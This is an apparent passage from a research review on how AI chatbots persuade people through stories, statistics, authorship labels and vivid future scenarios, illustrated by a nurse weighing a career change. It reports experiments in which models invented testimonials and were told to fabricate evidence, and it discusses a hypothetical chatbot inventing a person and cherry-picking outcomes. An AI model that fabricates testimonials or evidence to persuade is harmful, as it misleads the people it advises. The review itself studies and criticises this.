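| Mixed: choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 3.4 to 12.4 |
| Debate: argue like a professional advocate | +1.26 | 3.9 to 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Basic: "be as persuasive as you can" | 0 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| Storytelling: tell personal stories | −0.02 | 2.2 to 6.9 |
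| Moral reframing: appeal to the user's values | −0.78 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first and argue later | −1.53 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

Storytelling ranked sixth of eight, but it was practically level with the basic and norms instructions. The margin of error runs from about half a point below the basic instruction to almost half a point above it. The estimates from the separate rounds were −0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80, and all four could be due to chance.

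Models given the basic instruction moved people 8.34 points compared with the control group, so the stories must still have persuaded people by roughly the same amount. Models told to concentrate on information moved people 10.60 points, 27% more than those given the basic instruction. They also did better than models that could mix strategies, including storytelling.

Under the storytelling instruction, the model was to open with a short personal story about someone it had recently spoken to online, add emotional details, and invite the user to share similar experiences. It was also to work relevant facts into its stories and end with one about a better future. In this report's terms, the instruction combined invented testimonials with scenarios and some evidence. Under the information instruction, the model was to cite specific studies and build a logical case rather than appeal to emotion.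 Because the two styles of conversation differed in several ways at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of putting the same facts into a story.

### How much the facts explain

Hackenburg and colleagues think some instructions worked better than others largely because they produced more information-dense messages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to count the checkable claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.87). Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99.

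That rate is enough to explain the gap between information and storytelling. In the first three rounds, the information instruction produced about six more claims per conversation than storytelling. At 0.30 points each, those claims should add between 1.7 and 1.9 points, and the actual gaps were between 1.7 and 2.1. In the last round, it produced 15 more claims, which should have added 4.5 points, but the actual gap was 3.6. Some agreement is expected because the rate of 0.30 comes from these same conversations. Still, the agreement suggests that the stories did worse because they contained fewer factual claims, and that the story form neither helped nor hurt much.

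But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the last experiment, models made about 12 claims per conversation under the norms instruction and about four under the basic one, yet the norms instruction persuaded people slightly less. Storytelling also produced more claims than the basic instruction (seven against four) but was no more persuasive. The content of the claims probably matters too. For example, the share of voters who support a policy is as easy to check as its cost, but it is weaker evidence that the policy is a good idea.

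### The cost in accuracy

The information instruction, which was the most persuasive, also made models less accurate. A separate version of GPT-4o checked the claims using web searches. It rated 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under this instruction, against 78% under the others. The share fell from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 and from 73% to 45% for xAI's Grok 3. These models are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates may differ for newer ones.

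The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In the second experiment, the researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever that would be more convincing than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information instruction, but it was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appeared because a model that has to produce 20 or 30 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

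A nurse who receives the argument instead of the story may therefore be no better informed. If the chatbot is trying to persuade her to become a teacher, its figures may be wrong, and she may find them more convincing than Ruth's story, but she can at least look them up. The storytelling instruction led to a different kind of falsehood, because the models invented conversations with people online. A fact-checker can test a claim about hospital waiting times but not one about an unnamed stranger's bad week, so a score based on checkable claims probably misses most of the falsehoods in a made-up testimonial.

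Hackenburg and colleagues warn against concluding that stories are weak in general. People may see AI as less empathic than a human, which could weaken its stories more than its figures. The results show only that, on British political issues, these models were less persuasive when they told stories than when they gave information.

### Whether the effect of a story lasts longer

In the first of the *Science* experiments, the researchers contacted people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. They did not report how long the effect of each instruction lasted. Sheen (2025) followed a story group separately, and for longer, in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

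The 632 American participants rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys from 1 to 9. A control group then wrote a paragraph about their views. Everyone else had a short conversation with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, which argued for legalisation using either a utilitarian case based on the good of society, a deontological case based on rights and duties, emotional appeals, or a story. No reply could be longer than 100 words. Participants rated their attitude again straight afterwards and after one, seven and 18 weeks.

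The table shows the average change in each group, divided by how much the changes varied from person to person. These values cannot be compared with the differences between groups given earlier for other studies.

| Group | Straight after | One week | Seven weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
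| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

(The thesis gives no value for the story group straight after the conversation, so 0.52 is calculated from its test statistic.)

Sheen's thesis does not show that the effect of stories lasts longer than that of utilitarian arguments, because the changes in the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.77). Sheen reports in the summary that only narrative arguments remained effective at seven weeks. Only the story group still differed significantly from its starting point then (p = 0.045), but the utilitarian group's change was almost the same size and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). At 18 weeks, neither group's change was significant, and the utilitarian group's was very slightly larger.

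The conversations may not even have had a lasting effect. At 18 weeks, the four chatbot groups combined were still a little more favourable than at the start, but at both seven and 18 weeks they had not changed significantly more than the people who wrote a paragraph. The groups were small by then, with 89 people left in the story group at seven weeks and 68 at 18, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

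The story and the utilitarian argument may have done equally well because they had so much in common. In a sample exchange, the chatbot tells a story about Leila, a young woman with kidney failure in a mountain village, who meets a traveller willing to sell her a kidney. The chatbot turns each of the user's objections into another episode. When the user says a market would exploit the poor, a shady dealer approaches Leila, and when the user calls the idea immoral, she struggles with her conscience. But almost every reply ends with the same points about regulation and saved lives as the utilitarian version. Neither version contains figures, and Sheen notes that the chatbots relied on reasoning rather than facts. The thesis therefore did not compare a story with the dense, factual kind of argument that was more persuasive in the *Science* study.

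In a second experiment in the thesis, which had no story condition, 454 people described how well they remembered their conversation a week after it took place. Those with more vivid memories had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but the accuracy of their memories made no difference. If stories leave more vivid memories than arguments do, this could help their effects last. However, the correlation is weak, and people may remember a conversation vividly because it changed their minds.

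### Predicting someone else's reaction

*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct comparison of AI-written stories and statistics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a story and a statistical argument on each of three subjects: health, finance and politics. The texts were about 100 words long, and each of the 199 British participants read either stories or statistics.

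The participants predicted what a character would do after seeing a message, and did not report whether they themselves found it persuasive. In one example, Robert is wondering whether to take a drug called Celunova for his stomach trouble, and his friend Diane shows him a post about it. The participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely he was to take the drug. Celunova was invented so that nobody could have an opinion of it beforehand.

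Statistics were more persuasive than stories in posts about medicine, finance and politics, though the difference in politics was significant only when the label described an AI trained on political data. When the post about the drug Celunova carried a plain AI label, participants rated Robert's chances of taking it at 74 after reading statistics and 48 after reading a story. The corresponding ratings in finance were 58 and 44.

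These differences are large, but they don't show that statistics persuade people more. Participants were guessing how someone else would react, and many may believe that sensible people rely on statistics, whatever persuades the participants themselves. The comparison was also uneven, because people in a pilot study had already rated the statistical arguments as stronger. And the health story wasn't very absorbing. Maria, a teacher, misses work because of her stomach, takes Celunova and gets better, and the text then calls her recovery "a compelling endorsement". It reads like an advertisement, and a more absorbing story might have done better.

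The experiment also tested authorship labels. GPT-4 had written everything, but each post named one of four sources as its author: an AI, an AI trained on the subject, an average UK citizen or a human expert. On health, participants put the chance that the post about a medicine would persuade Robert at 77 when the label named a doctor, 71 for an average citizen, 57 for an AI trained on medical data and 56 for a plain AI. The order of the four sources was the same in finance and politics, although some of the gaps there could have been due to chance. Training on the subject made no reliable difference to the ratings for AI.

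On health and finance, the researchers found no difference in how the labels affected stories and statistics. But with only about 25 people for each combination of label and message, they could have missed a small or moderate difference. Teigen and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues, who found that speakers seem warmer when they tell stories and more competent when they use statistics. If people expect competence from an AI but not warmth, a label could weaken Ruth's story more than the argument.

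### Explanations that are not stories

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people read a table of facts about a stranger and judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

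Explanations led people to follow the AI more often but did not improve accuracy. The increase was clearest for the neutral style, and the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. When the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that people with explanations followed the wrong ones more often too. The explanations seem to have narrowed the gap between how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

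These explanations are probably not stories by the definition used here. The neutral prompt contained details such as the student's age, study time and absences, and an instruction to give a prediction and "an explanation why you have this prediction". The resulting text would be about a person, but it would not need to recount connected events. Marusich and colleagues call the explanations narrative because they are written in prose, unlike the lists of factors that many other systems produce. The experiment tested the effect of adding prose reasons to a prediction, so it can't show whether stories are better or worse than arguments.

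The experiment is still relevant to advice. Participants received feedback after every judgement and had 20 chances to learn when to trust the AI, while the nurse has one chance and will get no feedback for years. If a few sentences of fluent reasoning made people follow wrong predictions under those easier conditions, an argument for retraining could also mislead her, and there is no reason to think a story would be safer.

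The same researchers describe an earlier study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found prose accounts of an AI's reasoning more convincing than the technical output alone in at least 90% of cases. But the prose did not affect whether they agreed with the AI's decisions.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how much information the arguments and stories contained explain much of the pattern. The argument was more persuasive when it had many more facts than the story, as in the *Science* experiments and with Teigen's statistics. In Sheen's thesis, where neither had figures and both made similar points, they were about equally persuasive. A fair test would give people the same facts in both forms, and none of the three studies did that.

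The short length of the messages could also have put some of the stories at a disadvantage. Sheen limited messages to about 100 words, as did Teigen and colleagues. That is enough for half a dozen statistics, but it leaves a story little room to introduce a character and make the reader care what happens to her. In an earlier study that Teigen's group cites, Han and Fink found that people rated stories as more persuasive when they were more vivid, and statistics as more persuasive when there were more of them. A tight word limit makes both harder, though it probably limits vividness more. None of these experiments varied message length, so this remains a guess.

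Conversation makes AI more persuasive overall. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. It is unclear whether stories gain as much from conversation as arguments do. When a user objects to an argument, the model can answer with a new fact, but when she objects to a story, it has to change the plot, as the chatbot did with Leila. Having to write a reply every hundred words may also break the reader's absorption, much as background noise and pop-up messages did in the experiments on transportation. But the user can ask about the part of the story that interests her most, which she can't do with a printed story.

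A chatbot might also make up for weak stories by fitting them to the listener, such as by giving Ruth the nurse's own worries. In the *Science* experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average across all eight instructions, though its effect on stories in particular could differ. The models also had mostly political and demographic information about each user, such as party, age and education, along with the user's reasons for holding an opinion, but nothing like the nurse's account of her night shifts.

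The topics also suited arguments. Whether the UK should lift the two-child cap depends on how that would affect millions of people. Figures are the right evidence for this, and one family's story is a poor guide, however moving. Figures can answer only part of the nurse's question, because she also wants some idea of what her days would be like, so a story might deserve more influence over her choice than over a vote.

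What the AI experiments measured may be an even bigger obstacle to applying their results to life choices. The main outcome in every experiment was an opinion on a policy, a forecast of what a fictional person would do or a judgement about a stranger. In the review by Zebregs and colleagues, stories were weakest on beliefs and attitudes and strongest on intentions. If the same is true of AI-written messages, the AI experiments mostly measured persuasion where stories do worst. After reading about Ruth, the nurse might rate teaching no higher than someone who had read the figures, but still be more likely to apply.

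## Stories written by AI, and what happens when readers are told

The chatbot made up Ruth's story, and the nurse knows she is talking to a chatbot. These two facts could affect the nurse separately. Language models may write better or worse stories than people do. Readers may also respond differently to a story they believe an AI wrote, even if they are wrong. A researcher who compares a human story labelled "human" with an AI story labelled "AI" can't tell whether the text or the label caused any difference.

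Separating them takes a two-by-two design, in which the researcher varies the real author and the named author independently:

| | Label names a human | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote the story | Human story, true label | Human story, false label |
| An AI wrote the story | AI story, false label | AI story, true label |

Comparing AI and human stories under the same label shows whether AI stories work as well as human ones, while presenting the same story under different labels shows the effect of the label. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, tested every combination of author and label. Most other researchers have varied only one of the two.

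### Students against ChatGPT

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) varied only whether a student or ChatGPT wrote the story. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write a story that was "as entertaining as possible" and no longer than 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote one story on each of the same 100 subjects. The researchers gave each of 380 readers one of the 200 stories at random and didn't mention AI until the end.

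| Average rating (1 to 7) | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation, such as finding the story thought-provoking | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |
| Belief that an AI wrote it | 4.23 | 4.52 |

Readers enjoyed the two sets of stories equally but were slightly less absorbed in ChatGPT's. This difference in absorption, or transportation, was the only statistically significant one, and only just (*d* = 0.21, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.41). On average, readers couldn't reliably tell who had written what, although people who often used chatbots did somewhat better. Readers who suspected an AI were also less absorbed (a correlation of −0.18), but they gave their guess after reading, so their lack of absorption may have caused the suspicion rather than resulted from it.

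To find out why the students' stories were more absorbing, Appel and colleagues used software that counts words by category. The students wrote longer stories, with more words for time, space and movement and fewer for positive emotions, but these differences didn't explain the gap. Personal pronouns statistically accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25 points between the two groups. They made up 11.4% of the students' words and 8.9% of ChatGPT's, and the contrast was sharpest for "I", "me" and "my" (2.8% against 0.2%). Pronouns probably matter because a narrator who speaks as "I" makes it easier for readers to see events through a character's eyes. But the researchers didn't test versions of a story that differed only in their pronouns, and first-person stories may differ in other ways too.

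If pronouns cause the gap, it is easy to close. ChatGPT wrote its stories mostly in the third person because nobody had asked it to do otherwise. The nurse's chatbot also wrote about Ruth as "she", but a one-line instruction would have made it write in the first person, as Ruth.

### Fewer objections without more absorption

For a harder comparison, Chu and Liu took stories that earlier researchers had used to persuade people, gave GPT-4 a description of each and asked it to write its own version. More than 2,000 people took part, according to an essay on the study in Down To Earth.

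The results, as summarised in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, don't fit transportation theory neatly. In the first and third experiments, readers were about as absorbed in the AI versions as in the human ones but counterargued less. In the second, they were less absorbed in the AI version and counterargued about as much. If absorption is what stops people from objecting, a story that provokes fewer objections should be more absorbing, but the AI version wasn't more absorbing in any of the three experiments.

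Chu and Liu suggest that the AI stories seemed true to life because the model writes fluently and logically. That would also explain the lack of objections, since readers will notice less that seems false in a consistent story. But a chatbot can describe Ruth's classroom without contradicting itself and still be wrong about what teaching is like.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and later comparisons are more favourable to AI. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Raffloer and Green in which people enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI excerpts with excerpts by expert writers. When the models worked from an ordinary prompt, 516 college-educated readers chose the AI excerpt as better written in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.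 Another 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing preferred the human excerpts by a factor of nearly eight. Neither study measured persuasion. But most people who ask a chatbot for advice are not trained writers, so the faults that experts notice may not make them harder to persuade.

### What the wider evidence on AI persuasion adds

Across all kinds of message, AI and human persuaders come out level. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. (They report it as Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.)

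This average is weak evidence about stories, because only one of the seven studies, Chu and Liu's, used them. It supplied two of the 12 comparisons and 734 of the participants, or about 4%. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so AI may do better in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues suspect that it does worse where persuasion depends on empathy or on a story that feels authentic, because in the studies they reviewed, human texts were usually more vivid and personal and AI texts more analytical.

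*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 against messages by ordinary people, in favour of a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. The researchers offered the human writers $100 for the most persuasive message. Compared with a control group, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human messages was significant.

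About 94% of the people who read an AI message on the weapons ban thought a human had written it. Across the two experiments, though, readers rated the writer of an AI message as better informed, more logical and less angry than the writer of a human one. They also thought the writer less inclined to tell stories, by 9 points out of 100, the largest of these differences. The AI messages almost never used "I" (0.01% of words, against 0.66% in the human ones), the same habit that made ChatGPT's German stories less absorbing. Bai and colleagues asked for a persuasive message, not a story, so their results show how these models wrote by default rather than what they could do.

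*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which covered 121 experiments with AI and human communicators of many kinds. AI matched humans in its effect on attitudes and behaviour but had a weaker effect on intentions. Human-written stories had their advantage over statistics in their effect on intentions, so AI-written stories might lose some of that advantage, but the average covers too many kinds of message to show whether they do.

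### The same story under another name

In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) kept the text the same and changed only the stated author. They gave people short stories by human writers, telling some that an AI was the author and others that it was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956. In the first experiment, 325 people in Germany read about either a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Transportation averaged 4.91 out of 7 with the human label and 4.35 with the AI label, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. That is about twice the gap between the real student and ChatGPT stories.

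The second experiment, with 489 Americans, replicated the result for stories set in the present (*d* = 0.45). For science fiction, the difference was smaller and not significant (*d* = 0.17). Messingschlager and Appel had predicted that genre would matter because readers expect little from an AI writing about human experiences it has never had, but may credit it with some insight into robots. The nurse's story is about tiredness, money and a first winter in a new job, so by this reasoning it should suffer from being labeled as AI-written.

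The researchers did not measure whether the stories changed anyone's beliefs, but Chu and Liu did. In their experiments, an AI label made readers less absorbed in the story (less "transported"), led them to counterargue more, and weakened beliefs consistent with the story. This is the most direct evidence that knowing AI wrote a story makes it less persuasive. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu said that people dislike a story they think is by AI, "whether it was or not".

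*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found much less dislike of stories labelled as AI-written. In the experiment, 300 Americans each read one of two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude. The label named Claude or a human writer called J. Taylor, or there was no label. Average ratings, which combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, were 4.52 out of 7 for Claude, 4.72 for Taylor and 4.37 without a label. These differences could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but not a small one, and the researchers didn't measure transportation or persuasion.

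The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for Taylor and six for Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.29), perhaps because they valued the effort or because they assumed that a story they liked had taken work. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's than one labelled as Taylor's. Messingschlager and Appel had looked for a similar effect of attitudes to AI on transportation and found none.

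Many people also overlook labels. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 participants, or 14%, because they couldn't say which label they had seen. In Messingschlager and Appel's first experiment, 71 of 423 failed a similar check. The results therefore describe readers who noticed the label, and the average effect on everyone shown one would presumably be smaller.

### Why a label may matter less for a policy message

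Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on arguments. Each of 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the argument to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, it rose 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label, but neither difference was significant.

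The margins of error do not rule out a modest effect. The AI label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by up to 2.89 points compared with the human label, about 30% of the average change, and by up to 1.73 points compared with no label, about 18%. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older people also reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Most of the persuasive effect clearly remained even with the AI label.

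Labels may have done more damage to stories because it matters more who wrote them. A story about grief seems to need an author who knows what grief is like, whereas a reader can weigh a policy's costs without caring who compiled them. The science fiction result supports this, and Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could do more damage when an AI makes personal, human-like appeals. But labels can also weaken factual messages. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of false health claims less effective, though less so when the arguments were strong. Teigen and colleagues directly compared labels on stories and statistics and found no clear difference, but their participants were predicting a fictional character's reaction.

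Another possibility is that a label noticeably reduces readers' absorption in a story but barely changes the story's effect on their opinions. Suppose the correlations van Laer and colleagues found between transportation and attitudes (0.44) and beliefs (0.26) were entirely causal. A label that reduced transportation by 0.45 standard deviations would reduce attitude change by only about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.44) and belief change by about 0.12 (0.45 × 0.26). Reliably detecting an effect of 0.20 takes roughly 400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.12 takes more than 1,000. This possibility can't be the whole explanation, because Chu and Liu also found an effect on beliefs.

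How people act on a message often doesn't match what they say about its source. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment on advice, which is closer to the nurse's situation. People who learned that their adviser was an AI rated it as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

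The effect of a label may also depend on what readers infer from it. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in their implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and learning that an AI generated it removes that evidence. Labeling an argument for paying student athletes doesn't remove its evidence in the same way, because readers can still check the figures. A testimonial is more like the photograph, since it persuades by claiming that someone lived through the events.

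Readers can also infer too much from an AI label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubted labelled headlines, even when they were true or written by humans, because they assumed that an AI had done all the work.

### Four things an adviser could disclose

An adviser that tells a story could disclose at least four facts about it. Research on authorship labels covers only one, and the closest evidence on the other three comes mostly from human-written stories.

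| What the adviser discloses | What the chatbot might tell the nurse | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the story | "I'm an AI, and I wrote this." | Several experiments with stories, with mixed results |
| The events are invented | "Ruth doesn't exist." | Fact and fiction labels on human-written stories, which made little difference to beliefs |
| The story is meant to persuade | "A training college pays for this service and wants you to apply." | Warnings before advertisements that told stories, which weakened the advertisements |
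| How the adviser chose the case | "I chose a nurse who was happy with the change. About 42 in 100 are." | A notice that a school-leaver's story was untypical, which did not stop it influencing readers |

No known experiment has tested the last three disclosures on an AI-written story given to someone as advice about their own life. Existing tests also leave out important details, such as how often other outcomes occur. A notice that a story is atypical might work better if it included that base rate.

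The nurse's case shows why disclosing AI authorship can't replace other disclosures. The label "An AI wrote this" would be true whether the chatbot had condensed a real nurse's published account or invented Ruth. It would also be true whether the chatbot was run by a neutral careers service or by a company that earns a commission on every application, and whether the story described a typical outcome or the happiest one the chatbot could generate.

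The nurse also learns nothing new from the label, because she opened the chatbot herself. In the experiments, the label corrected an assumption. Without it, 39% of Gallegos's participants thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. If knowing that an AI wrote a story weakens its influence, Ruth's story has already been weakened in this way, and any influence it has on the nurse is what remains. A label could still matter if the chatbot presented the text as another nurse's own words, because she might then forget that a model had produced it, though she would mainly need to know whether that other nurse exists.

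In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) worked with a US school district on a disputed plan to redraw school zones. They used language models to turn 2,480 comments from parents, staff and students into 124 first-person stories, each combining several people's comments under a single narrator. The experiences were real but the narrators were made up, so the stories were neither entirely true nor entirely invented.

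Most of the 21 community members interviewed accepted the use of AI once they knew how much material there was and that people had checked the stories. Some objected instead to the narrator, and one said "we've just created an avatar parent". In a separate online experiment with 198 American parents, the researchers revealed at the end that an AI had written the stories. Many didn't mind, because the stories still seemed typical of real parents, but several were upset, especially among those who had read stories rich in personal experience. Readers had trusted these stories more than stories made up mostly of opinions (3.64 against 3.26 out of 5), which may explain the stronger reaction. Parents who read the experience-rich stories had not changed their minds about school zones any more than the other groups had.

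The researchers' selection of comments also raised a worry about cherry-picking, which an authorship label could not have settled. One interviewee said that links to the original comments eased this worry, but she doubted that anyone would click on them. Visitors opened a link in only 12% of sessions. A link can show that a comment is real, but a reader would have to open many to learn whether it is typical. Another interviewee suggested a simpler solution, such as stating that 75% of people had a problem with transport. A similar statement about how typical Ruth's story is could help the nurse, and she would need it just as much if a human careers adviser had told her the story.

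## Vivid scenarios of a person's own future

The chatbot's third answer to the nurse did not mention Ruth. It described a Tuesday in May ten years from now, when the nurse teaches a class and then walks home in daylight. This kind of scenario differs from a story about someone else because the reader is the main character and the events are forecasts.

The nurse can doubt that Ruth's choice would suit her, because Ruth may have had more savings or more patience with teenagers. She can't make that comparison with the scenario, because its main character has the nurse's own history and hopes, which she gave the chatbot. She can still ask how likely the events are, but a line such as "you have slept all night" gives her nothing to judge that by. She may become as absorbed in the scenario as in any story, although researchers have mostly studied this absorption, called transportation, with stories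 about other people.

### Picturing the future and caring about it

Episodic future thinking means imagining a particular event in one's own future in detail, as if living through it. The nurse may already know that teachers have long summer holidays, but she is thinking in this way only when she pictures herself on the first morning of one. According to *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), this kind of imagining uses some of the same brain networks as remembering, and in some experiments it led people to smoke less or eat more healthily.

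Future self-continuity is how connected a person feels to the person they will become. Researchers usually measure it by asking how similar people expect to be to their future selves, how vividly they can imagine those selves and how much they like them. People who feel more connected tend to save more money and get better academic results. In one study, bank customers who saw images of their older selves were 16% more likely than a control group to pay into a retirement account. In another, convicted offenders who talked to an aged version of themselves in virtual reality drank and overspent less a week later.

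In most of this research, there was little doubt about what the older self would want. A smoker knows she will be glad to have quit, but the cigarette is in her hand and the illness is decades away. The nurse, however, could be glad at 59 to have chosen either job. Feeling closer to her older self gives her a reason to choose carefully but doesn't help her decide which one. If a chatbot makes only one of the two futures vivid, she may direct all her extra concern to that one.

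### Why an imagined event seems more likely

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups made similar predictions of how many games the team would win. In both experiments, some students also had to explain how the event came about, but this made no further difference.

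Carroll's explanation is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. This often works because common events come to mind easily. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event easy to picture, such as a chatbot's detailed description of it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter tested the idea on events in people's own lives four years after Carroll's study. People who had imagined winning a contest or being arrested thought that event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers then went to homeowners who were about to be offered cable television. They told some about its benefits and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits at home. About 47% of those who had imagined the benefits later subscribed, against 20% of those who had only been told about them.

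This result is unusually useful because the study compared a scenario with plain information and counted actual purchases. But a household can cancel a cable subscription, and most people already know what watching television is like. It is unclear how much of the effect would carry over to a decision that requires a year's training and several thousand pounds.

### Why added detail makes a scenario less likely

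Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge otherwise, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, 115 people at a forecasting conference estimated the chance of an event in the following year. Half were asked about the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations. The others were asked about the Soviet Union invading Poland and the two countries then suspending relations. The second group gave an average estimate of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first, even though an invasion is only one of many events that could lead to a suspension.

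Critics have argued that some of these errors come from the wording. In the best-known example, most people rated Linda, a former student activist, as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, and fewer people make the error when asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description. That objection doesn't explain the forecasters' answers, because each of them saw only one version of the question. Mentioning the invasion seems to have raised their estimates because, like a good plot, it gave them a reason for the break.

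The nurse's scenario depends on several steps going right. Suppose these steps have the following invented chances. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of completing any step is the product of all the chances up to and including that one.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| She finishes the course | 0.85 | 0.85 |
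| She finds a job at a school within walking distance | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| She is still teaching at 39 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| She is happier than she was on the ward | 0.6 | 0.18 |

No single step looks unlikely, but the whole scenario has a chance of about 0.18 (0.85 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6). Leaving out the walk home would double that to 0.36 if the distance to the school doesn't affect the other steps, but the walk and the daylight help make the scenario easy to picture. The girl's model lung and the two balloons lower the chance further, by an amount that would be hard to estimate.

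Any future described in this much detail is unlikely, including one in which she remains a nurse, so a chance of 0.18 is no reason to stay on the ward. Many of the other 82 outcomes in 100 could suit her well. For example, she could be just as happy at a school she reaches by bus. The mistake would be to compare one attractive day as a teacher with everything she knows about nursing, good and bad.

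### Predicting how a change will feel

Even a scenario that came true could mislead the nurse about how she would feel. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, which psychologists call the impact bias. In a 1998 study, Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected the outcome to affect their happiness for years, but past candidates who had been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

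Poonsiriwong and colleagues list three causes. Focalism is giving too much weight to one part of the future and ignoring the rest. Immune neglect is failing to foresee how well one will cope. Projection bias is assuming that one's current state will last, as the nurse might if she asks her question after four night shifts in a row.

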